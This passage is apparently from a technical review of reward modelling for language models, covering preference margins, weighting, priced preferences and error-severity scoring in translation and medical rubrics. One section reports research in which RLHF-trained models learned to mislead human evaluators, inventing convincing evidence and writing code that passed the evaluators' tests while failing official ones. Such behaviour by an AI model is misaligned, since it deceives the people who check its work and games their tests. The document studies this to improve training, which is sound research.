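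The resulting 8-billion-parameter grader averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. The paper calls this state of the art but doesn't compare it with Skywork-Reward-V2, whose best model averages 96.0%. Writing out reasons makes a grader easier to inspect, but so far it hasn't made up for worse training data.

Language models that judge answers tend to favour their own output. If a developer uses a model to grade answers from the same model or a close relative, this preference could directly affect the training. Fein and colleagues found a related effect in reward models, whose scores rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, though for some models it was between 0.2 and 0.4.

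A rubric can introduce a bias even if the grader follows it faithfully. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make a grader reward flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and with matching rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. That effect is small given that the values were chosen to encourage flattery, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions. Showing models a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, increasing inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

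### Whether training widens the gap

A biased reward model does harm only when someone uses it to choose answers or train on them. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of flattery increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, such as giving warmer feedback on arguments the user liked. But the model already flattered users before then, so the reward model wasn't the only cause. In the best-of-N test on a newer Anthropic reward model, choosing from more candidates left the share of disempowering answers roughly unchanged. In the *BiasReducer* experiments, Liu and colleagues trained language models with the original and edited versions of one reward model. The models trained with the edited version padded and flattered less, at similar quality. These results suggest that training passes on a reward model's biases, though not always in full.

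More worryingly, training may make errors harder for people to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students in computer science and engineering had ten minutes to test it.

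The researchers measured how often evaluators approved wrong answers. For reading, they trained with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
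|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models became hardly any more accurate. Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models, using the full three minutes on reading questions, as they had before training, and spending slightly longer on programs. On reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and some failed most of the official tests while passing every test that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

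Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and argued that the training setup had made this outcome likely. The reward models for the reading task weren't given the story, so they could reward correct answers only by luck. The language model was given fewer than 500 tokens of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, about 88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a model can learn to make its answers sound right but can't learn to answer correctly.

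The critics reran the version with the Arena-based reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward to more than 70%, whereas in the original setup it had slipped as the reward rose. When they used the new model and prompts with the stories cut as before, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but it doesn't fully explain why the original model got worse.

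Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long article either and many training systems shorten their inputs. They added that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

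The critics are right that a competent developer would show the reward model the story, but the original setup resembles some real cases. A rater without the leaflet can't tell which dose to reward, and a reward model trained on that rater's choices may learn mainly what a trustworthy answer sounds like. The criticism also applies less to the programming result. The critics found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't expect this to explain most of the effect and didn't rerun that experiment.

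They didn't rerun the human study either. The measured rise in false approvals therefore still holds for the original models, but nobody in the dispute has measured whether people would approve more wrong answers from the repaired model.

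## Asking raters how much better one answer is

The simplest way to learn how strongly a rater prefers an answer is to ask. Meta did this for Llama 2, a family of chat models that it released in 2023 for anyone to download. Raters chose between two answers and then marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023). Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

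### The margin loss in Llama 2

Meta used these labels by adding one term to the usual loss for reward models:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The number $m$ is how much further ahead the chosen answer must score to get the same loss as under the usual formula, and it is larger when the rater's preference is stronger. If the chosen answer leads by 3, the usual loss is only 0.05, so the pair has almost no effect on training. With $m = 3$ the loss is 0.69, the same as for two equal scores under the usual formula, so training keeps widening the gap.

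Meta tried a small and a large version of $m$ on its helpfulness data. The last three columns show how often the reward model scored the rater's choice higher:

| Rater's label | Small $m$ | Large $m$ | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
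| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin added about half a percentage point overall and 1.6 points at most. These figures only measure whether the scores are in the right order, so they don't show whether the gaps between scores became more realistic. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that this could cause trouble in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

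A larger problem is that the strongest label covers a wide range of improvements. A rater can mark one answer "significantly better" than a refusal and another "significantly better" than one that recommends a lethal dose, and both get $m = 3$. A slight improvement gets $m = 1$, so the scale can't express a ratio of 500 to 1.

Meta handled safety mostly in other ways. Raters followed separate instructions for safety and marked whether each answer was safe, and Meta used their data to train a second reward model. It left out every pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer answers. This keeps some bad labels out of training, but it also removes the pairs that would show how often raters prefer an unsafe answer.

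A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. This may be because a reward model with more data can learn from raters' choices alone which differences they care about most.

Raters for Llama 3 still graded their preferences on four levels, but Meta used the grades only to select data. It trained on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest. This removes many pairs where the choice was nearly arbitrary, but it could also remove some of the most useful ones. For example, two answers that differ only in one digit of a dose look nearly identical, so a hurried rater could easily call one of them marginally better.

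### A margin or a weight

A developer can also use preference strength as a weight on the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the two options on the same data. Their raters graded each preference as slight (1), ordinary (2) or strong (3), and the weighted loss multiplies by that grade:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

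Multiplying by 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. The difference from a margin is easiest to see in how hard a pair pushes the two scores apart, which is the slope of the loss. For a strong preference:

| Current lead of the chosen answer | Usual loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly misranked) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 3 (correctly ranked) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

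A margin mostly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and makes almost no difference to pairs it gets badly wrong. A weight of three triples a pair's effect on training however the model currently ranks it, so if fixing a strong preference means getting a slight one wrong, the strong one counts three times as much. This is closer to what a developer needs when improvements conflict.

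The weight did better overall in Wang and colleagues' test of reward models. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known, the usual loss and the margin both scored 91.5, and the weight scored 92.7. On the safety questions, however, the margin scored highest at 94.6, followed by the weight at 93.2 and the usual loss at 90.5.

The advantage nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues used the same three losses to train chat models directly with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares models, the scores were 52.8 for the usual loss, 52.6 for the margin and 52.9 for the weight, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points.

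Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found the opposite order. They trained a small Llama model on answers that language models had scored, and used the differences between those scores as preference strengths. The version with margins beat plain DPO 61.3% of the time, and the weighted version beat it 53.7% of the time. A reward model trained on the same AI scores judged the answers, so these win rates may not match what people would choose. The two papers don't establish which loss is better.

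*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) fixes a different weakness. The usual loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between two answers' scores even when the answers are almost equally good. The paper instead sets a target probability that the better answer is preferred, near 50% for a small difference in quality and near 100% for a large one. Training stops widening the gap once the scores imply that probability. With a 7-billion-parameter model and differences taken from Reddit votes, this raised the score on a chat benchmark from 6.49 to 7.23 out of 10. With differences taken from GPT-4's ratings, the gain was only 0.13.

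### How well raters agree on strength

People find it hard to agree on how strong a preference is. Three to five raters graded most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, and their agreement on direction and strength was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still differed widely. Agreement rose to 0.843. They also dropped pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, 22% of the total, and agreement rose to 0.878.

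Some of that improvement is automatic, since removing disagreements always raises agreement. The filter can also remove the most important grade. Suppose three raters find the warm answer about fever medicine slightly better, and a fourth notices the tenfold dose and marks the short answer much better. The filter keeps the three most similar grades, which come from the raters who missed the error, and discards the fourth.

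There is also evidence for collecting finer labels. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues found that finer labels improved reward models, and that including some ties helped too. Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties because they wanted raters to look harder for differences.

Chittepu and colleagues avoid grades altogether by asking which of two preferences is stronger. One pair might contrast a right dose with a wrong one, and the other a lovely birthday message with a curt one. If the labeller says that the first preference is stronger, then

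$$r(\text{right dose}) - r(\text{wrong dose}) > r(\text{lovely}) - r(\text{curt})$$

Training uses the model's current estimate of the smaller gap as the margin for the larger one. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so raters' responses contain some of the information about trade-offs that ordinary choices leave out.

To test a realistic version, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare preferences drawn from 5,000 pairs. The resulting model beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a model that used numerical scores as margins. No people took part, so it is unclear whether human raters find comparing preferences easier than grading.

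In a related experiment, they represented every preference equally in the training data, including the weak ones. The model then ranked 80.0% of test pairs correctly, up from 71.1% with randomly drawn comparisons, but its win rate fell from 62.4% to 57.8%. The researchers think it learned weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. If so, a model can rank more pairs correctly and still write worse answers, which is a good reason not to judge training by ranking accuracy.

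### Using time and agreement as clues

Raters tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so a labelling site may be able to record how long each choice takes instead of asking how much better one answer is. But these times also vary because some raters are slow at everything and some answers take longer to read.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, handle this by comparing times only within similar groups, such as choices by one rater. Their method puts the choices in each group in order, from fastest to slowest, and ignores how many seconds separate them. It then trains the reward model to reproduce that order. If $s_j$ is the lead that the reward model gives the chosen answer in the $j$-th choice, the probability of the order is

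$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}$$

Each factor is the chance that choice $j$ comes next among those left. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary choice with a lead of zero, which always comes last. It keeps the leads positive, so the model learns both which answer the rater preferred and how strongly. With only one choice in the group, the formula becomes $e^{s}/(1+e^{s})$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

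In simulations where response times did reflect preference strength, the method matched ordinary training while using only 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four judgements per pair, and scored the reward models on a newer version of RewardBench. Agreement among the four raters raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Response times did poorly. The raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

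The failure of response times may be specific to this dataset, because the raters also had to grade several qualities and write justifications, which made the recorded times hard to interpret. But even without those extra tasks, response times can mislead when an answer needs checking. A rater can reject a curt reply in seconds, while one who looks up a dose may need several minutes. The method would record the preference about tone as strong and the one about the dose as weak.

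Agreement has a similar weakness. If all four raters prefer a warmer reply to a curt one, but only three notice a wrong dose, the method ranks the preference for the warmer tone above the preference for the correct dose. The 3-point gain is evidence that agreement helps a reward model predict which answers are better, but it doesn't show that the model learned which differences matter most.

### Putting a price on the difference

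Asking raters for a dollar amount avoids the main limitation of labels such as "slightly better", because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that choices alone can't always identify the best model, therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's public dataset.

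The five raters were undergraduates and experienced labellers from the freelance site Upwork. They put the better answer on top and typed the most money they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some of the data, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They reported that adding an amount took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

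Whitfill and Slocum then trained the model to reproduce the amounts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) - w\big)^2$$

Here $w$ is the amount. The loss is zero when the gap between the scores equals $w$, and it rises if the gap is too small or too large. When two answers start with equal scores, the loss pushes the scores apart in proportion to $w$, so it pushes 500 times as hard for a medical correction worth $100 as for a change of wording worth 20 cents. The usual loss would push equally hard in both cases. Replacing $r_\theta$ with DPO's scores removes the need for a reward model, and Whitfill and Slocum call that version cardinal DPO.

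They also proved that the method always finds the developer's favourite attainable model if it has accurate amounts for every possible pair of answers. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the developer however much they have already spent. It also uses the developer's own valuations, whereas in practice hired raters provide the amounts.

Some raters name higher prices for everything, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. This is sensible for ordinary differences in generosity, but it shrinks rare, very large amounts. Suppose two raters each price 5,000 improvements, and their amounts usually vary by about $1. One of them also notices a fatal error and offers $10,000 to fix it. That offer raises the rater's standard deviation to about $141, so the offer counts as about 71 units. A $1 improvement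 from the other rater still counts as one unit, so fixing the fatal error is worth about 71 of those improvements instead of 10,000.

After this adjustment, the amounts clustered near the middle, with few extreme values. Whitfill and Slocum take the smooth distribution as a sign that combining the raters' data caused no problems. But if the amounts reflected the stakes, a few should be enormous, because most errors are trivial and a few could kill someone. Either the conversations contained very few dangerous errors or the raters didn't give much larger amounts for them.

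In one of the paper's examples, raters valued an improvement at 6.34 adjusted units because the worse answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In another, they valued an improvement at 0.13 units when it made an accurate explanation of the nuclear family more formal and informative. The first value is about 49 times the second, which seems reasonable, but raters could tell that "#NAME?" was a bad answer without checking any facts.

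### Three experiments with prices

In the first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so raters could judge each model as a whole as well as choose between the individual answers and price them. The researchers trained on either the choices or the prices to select one model from each pair. Training on the prices selected the model that the rater preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on the choices.

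The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In these, the amounts were right 91.7% of the time and the choices 33.3%. The percentages add to more than 100 because either model counted as correct when the rater liked both equally. These figures imply 12 such ties, which leaves 32 cases where only the amounts were right and 4 where only the choices were.

This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that choices lack, and that counting wins was still enough in most cases, at least with three prompts. Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several ways of arranging the labelling and expanded the one that looked promising, so the measured advantage may be somewhat too large.

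The second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model supplied the "true" value of every answer, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on either the exact difference in value between two answers or only which answer was better. Training on the exact differences improved average value about 50% more, and it had improved it more after 2,000 steps than the other method had after 14,000. This suggests how much there is to gain if raters could report values perfectly, which real raters can't do. The same reward model was also used to judge the results.

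For the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained the same kind of model on the real amounts. Except in the last row, the table shows how often the trained model ranked two answers as the rater had:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by the rater's amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
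| Substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts made the model less accurate on style and more accurate on substance, which is the pattern one would hope for. But accuracy on substance rose by only 2.4 percentage points, and even the better model ranked fewer than half of the substantive pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 55% in relative terms, but by only 2.1 points.

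The paper gives no margins of error for these results. The apparently large loss on style may rest on very little data, since 66.7% and 55.6% are also what six and five correct pairs out of nine would give. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. The table uses 0.1. At 0.01, accuracy on all pairs was 50.0% with choices and 65.0% with amounts, while at 0.25 it was 34.0% with both. Amounts did at least as well as choices at every setting, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

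An AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. Claude saw which answer the rater had chosen and had to describe that answer's advantage, but it didn't have to judge whether the rater was right. If a rater had chosen the answer with 1,800 milligrams, Claude could have labelled its extra detail a substantive improvement, and a model that agreed with the rater would then have scored higher on substance.

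Scores on tests with known answers barely changed. Training on amounts instead of choices moved the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 33.3% to 33.7%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 56.7% to 56.4%. Whitfill and Slocum expected this, since the method is meant to change priorities, not teach facts. So none of the three experiments shows that models trained on amounts make fewer serious errors. The first and third mostly measured agreement with raters' preferences, and the second measured scores from a reward model.

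### What a rater pays for an error nobody noticed

The price a rater offers can only reflect what they have noticed. A rater who misses the wrong dose won't offer anything to correct it, and may offer $5 for the warm answer that contains it. Training then raises the dangerous answer's score until it is the full $5 above the other answer's. Asking for an amount makes this worse, because a confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one.

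Prices can help a great deal if at least a few raters notice. Suppose that 10% of raters spot the wrong dose and would pay $100 for the short, correct answer, while the other 90% would pay $1 for the warm one. Choices favour the warm answer by nine to one. But the average amount is

$$0.10 \times 100 - 0.90 \times 1 = 9.10$$

dollars in favour of the correct answer, and a squared-error loss fits the average. In this example, the correct answer comes out ahead as long as just over 1% of raters notice the error. This is a real advantage over choices, and it applies to any danger that a minority can recognise.

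The current dataset can't make full use of it, because only one rater priced each training example. Nine times out of ten, that rater would have missed the wrong dose. The reward model would have to learn from other examples that raters occasionally give very high prices when a dose is wrong, and also learn to tell a wrong dose from a right one. Collecting several prices for each medical answer would help more, as long as the developer didn't discard the unusual ones as outliers.

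Even an attentive rater may misjudge the stakes, because raters usually can't tell how an answer will be used. One could ask raters to score severity separately and use that score as the weight, which would at least not depend on how strongly the rater feels.

### What economists have learned about stated prices

Economists have long asked people to put prices on things that aren't sold in a market. The method, called contingent valuation, is common in estimates of environmental damage. Whitfill and Slocum cite its record as a reason to trust willingness to pay, but economists have argued for decades about whether the prices people state reflect how much they value those things.

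One dispute is about insensitivity to scale, which economists usually call scope insensitivity. In the best-known test, from the early 1990s, researchers asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in oil-holding ponds. Separate groups heard that the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Their average offers were about $80, $78 and $88, so the offer for 200,000 birds was only 10% higher than the offer for 2,000.

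The shoppers may have priced how bad they felt about an oil-soaked bird, which doesn't depend on how many birds there are. If raters price errors the same way, they might offer $80 to fix advice that would cause a stomach ache and $88 to fix advice that would cause liver failure. Training would then treat the two errors as almost equally important, even though raters answered in dollars.

The economist Richard Carson defended the method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*. He traced the claim that people ignore scale to Kahneman, who argued in 1986 from a graph of what people would pay to clean up lakes in Canada. Carson counted more than 30 tests that used separate groups of people, though critics had said there were few apart from those by Kahneman and by researchers working for the oil company Exxon. The bird survey is therefore one test among many, and it does not show that people always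 ignore scale.

A survey can pass such a test and still be a poor guide for training. It passes as long as people offer significantly more for the larger benefit. If they offer $80 to save 2,000 birds and $120 to save 200,000, the survey passes, even though they offer only 1.5 times as much to save 100 times as many birds. Training on amounts depends on these ratios, because its purpose is to decide how many small improvements are worth one large one. People may have good reasons not to value birds in proportion to their number, but a developer would want an error that harms 100 times as many people to count for much more than 1.5 times as much.

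*Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) found that separate groups offered significantly more to protect a larger set of species than a smaller one, but that the difference was not significant when the same people valued both sets. Seeing both sets might be expected to make people more consistent, and the conflict surprised the researchers, who saw it as a reason to question the validity of the answers. Raters who put a value on thousands of improvements are like the people who valued both sets, though they also get far more practice than someone answering a single survey.

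Some critics trust the prices people give for things they use themselves more than the prices they give for things they only care about from a distance, such as wild birds. Other critics don't make this distinction. If the distinction is right, users' prices for answers to their own questions should be more reliable than paid raters' prices for answers to questions they didn't ask.

Economists also run adding-up tests, which check whether people would pay as much for a whole package as for its parts bought one after another. Whitfill and Slocum's method relies on a similar property when it adds up values across prompts, and their first experiment suggests that the property holds fairly well for three prompts. Adding-up tests are more contentious in environmental surveys, where one test published in 2015 led to a series of replies, including Whitehead (2024). Whitehead accepts one correction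 from the researchers who ran the test, says it leaves the conclusions unchanged, and defends 11 other alleged mistakes as mostly standard practice.

Whitfill and Slocum's raters may also have stated higher prices than they would really pay, a tendency called hypothetical bias, because they never had to hand over any money. The researchers admit that real payments would be better, but cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that stated and real prices don't differ greatly.

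If a rater exaggerated every price by the same factor, such as by doubling them all, it wouldn't affect training, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor. The bias does harm only if people exaggerate some prices more than others. For example, they might overstate what they would pay for safety because it sounds responsible, though that could push training in a useful direction.

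The bigger problem with hypothetical payment may be that it gives raters no reason to check the answers. Someone about to spend $100 on a better medical answer would probably first make sure it was better. Whitfill and Slocum's raters earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreeing with one another, so a rater who spent five minutes looking up a dose that everyone else had missed could have lost money by rating the answers correctly.

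## Scoring errors by their severity

Professional translation reviewers often list a text's errors and add up points for them instead of giving one overall score. This makes reviewers look for errors, and it separates how much an error counts from how strongly anyone feels about it. But a reviewer still has to notice an error such as a wrong dose, and someone has to decide how many points it gets.

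### Counting errors in translations

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. It offers a standard list of translation errors, which each team can shorten or extend. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for judging machine translation. Reviewers mark each faulty passage and give it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but wouldn't mislead.

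| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to list its errors | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A segment is usually a sentence or two, and reviewers mark at most five errors in each. An error's severity affects the score more than its category does. A misplaced space carries a penalty of 0.1 points, but dropping the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" carries a penalty of 5 because it changes the meaning.

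Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of translation systems and a clear separation between them, so the weight doesn't imply that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. The MQM standard also suggests a "critical" level, with 1, 10 and 100 points for minor, major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues left it out because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. That use is much clearer when a chatbot answers a medical question, so the case for a critical level is stronger there.

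They tested the method on texts from WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in ten translations of each text, some by people and some by machines. A separate group of professionals gave overall scores from 0 to 6, and so did crowdworkers. WMT had already collected its own scores from 0 to 100, which for Chinese to English came from crowdworkers. The table shows how some of the Chinese-to-English translations ranked:

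| Translation | WMT crowd, overall score | Second crowd, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, marking errors | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.34 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.85 |

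The WMT crowd ranked a professional's translation last, behind all eight machine systems. The professionals who marked errors ranked both human translations far above every machine system. Even among the machine systems alone, the two groups agreed on the order of only 18 of the 28 pairs.

Professionals who gave only overall scores produced almost the same ranking as those who listed errors, so most of the difference between the professionals' ranking and that of WMT's crowdworkers seems to come from expertise. The crowdworkers also had a handicap, because they compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original. Listing errors made more difference to the scores of individual segments, on which the two groups of professionals agreed only moderately (a correlation of about 0.5).

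The exact weights hardly mattered here either. The ten translations had nearly the same number of minor errors, which accounted for 0.74 to 0.82 penalty points per segment, while major errors accounted for 2.71 to 5.08. Counting only major errors gives almost the same ranking. Weights matter much more when one answer has fewer major errors and the other has fewer minor ones, as with the two answers about fever medicine.

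Even professionals differed in how harshly they marked. Of the six who marked the Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, although each saw a similar mix of work.

Error marking has since become routine at WMT, mostly in a simpler form. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced this form, in which annotators mark faulty passages and their severity, then give an overall score. It was faster and cheaper than MQM at the same quality, and it didn't need MQM experts. In 2025 the conference used it for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. WMT (2026) has moved to a contrastive version. WMT also runs a contest for programs that find errors and predict their severity.

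There is still no agreed scale for error severity. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a contest entry, grades errors from 1 to 4 and adds up the grades, so the worst error counts only four times as much as the slightest. *LQM* (2026) gives 1, 5 and 25 points to minor, major and critical errors. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a paper on translating memes, drops the critical level because its researchers found no meaningful difference between critical and major errors, which is probably true for memes.

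### Points from physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies a similar idea to medical answers, except that the criteria are written before the answers are graded. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, typically 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a nonzero score from −10 to 10, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used these criteria to grade Google's AI search summaries, counted 28,962 criteria for content to include and 12,218 for content to avoid.

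A language model, usually GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula for one conversation:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all the positive points}}$$

An answer that does several forbidden things can score below zero. A model's overall score is its average across conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

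GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the average physician reached 0.65. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, reached only 0.62, so the choice of grader matters.

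These figures are less impressive than they sound because physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Physicians disagreed more often than average, in 25.8% of cases, on emergency referrals, where mistakes can be very serious.

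Some of this disagreement looks fixable. The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when the conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas checked whether a few unusually strict or lenient physicians were responsible. Removing the votes of seven such physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

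All these results concern whether an answer met a criterion. They don't show whether two physicians would give the criterion the same number of points, which matters just as much for the score.

HealthBench Professional, one of several successors to HealthBench, contains 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. At least three physicians adjudicated each case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the benchmark's scores are adjusted for length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

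Physicians can write medically correct criteria that still measure badly because each one bundles several requirements together. If a criterion asks for the right dose and a list of warning signs, an answer that lacks only the warning signs gets the same zero as one with a dangerous dose. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria for this kind of bundling. Splitting those criteria and regrading the same answers shifted scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations, but didn't change the order of the six models tested.

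### Scoring the fever-medicine answers three ways

Answer A to the parent's question is warm and well organised but gives 1,800 milligrams. Answer B reads "180 mg. Wait six hours before another." The scores below are invented.

Suppose first that raters give an overall impression from 1 to 5. Those who miss the wrong dose in answer A give A 4.5, those who notice it give A 1, and everyone gives answer B 3. If one rater in ten notices, A averages 4.15 and wins easily. About 43% would have to notice before B won, because nobody can give A less than 1.

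Now suppose that a reviewer finds the wrong dose and scores the errors with Freitag and colleagues' weights. A has one major error and no minor ones. B has five minor errors, including its curt tone and the missing warning signs. The answers tie at 5 error points each. B wins if the wrong dose gets more than 5 points, such as the 25 that *LQM* gives to a critical error.

But *LQM* also divides the penalty points by the number of words. That is sensible for translations of the same text, which have similar lengths, but B has 7 words and A might have 200. Even with a 25-point penalty for the wrong dose, A would score 87.5 out of 100 and B would score 29. The penalty for the wrong dose would have to exceed 143 points to reverse the ranking.

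For the third method, suppose a physician has written this rubric:

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 180 mg as the dose | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Says how long to wait between doses | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lists warning signs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sets the information out clearly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the parent's worry | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 15 | 11 |

A still wins, by 68% to 50%, even though the right dose is worth more than any other criterion. For A to lose, the rubric needs a separate overdose penalty of more than 4 points. With HealthBench's maximum of 10, A drops to 23% and loses. But if the rubric had three more 3-point criteria that only A met, A would lead by 13 points before the penalty, and 10 wouldn't be enough.

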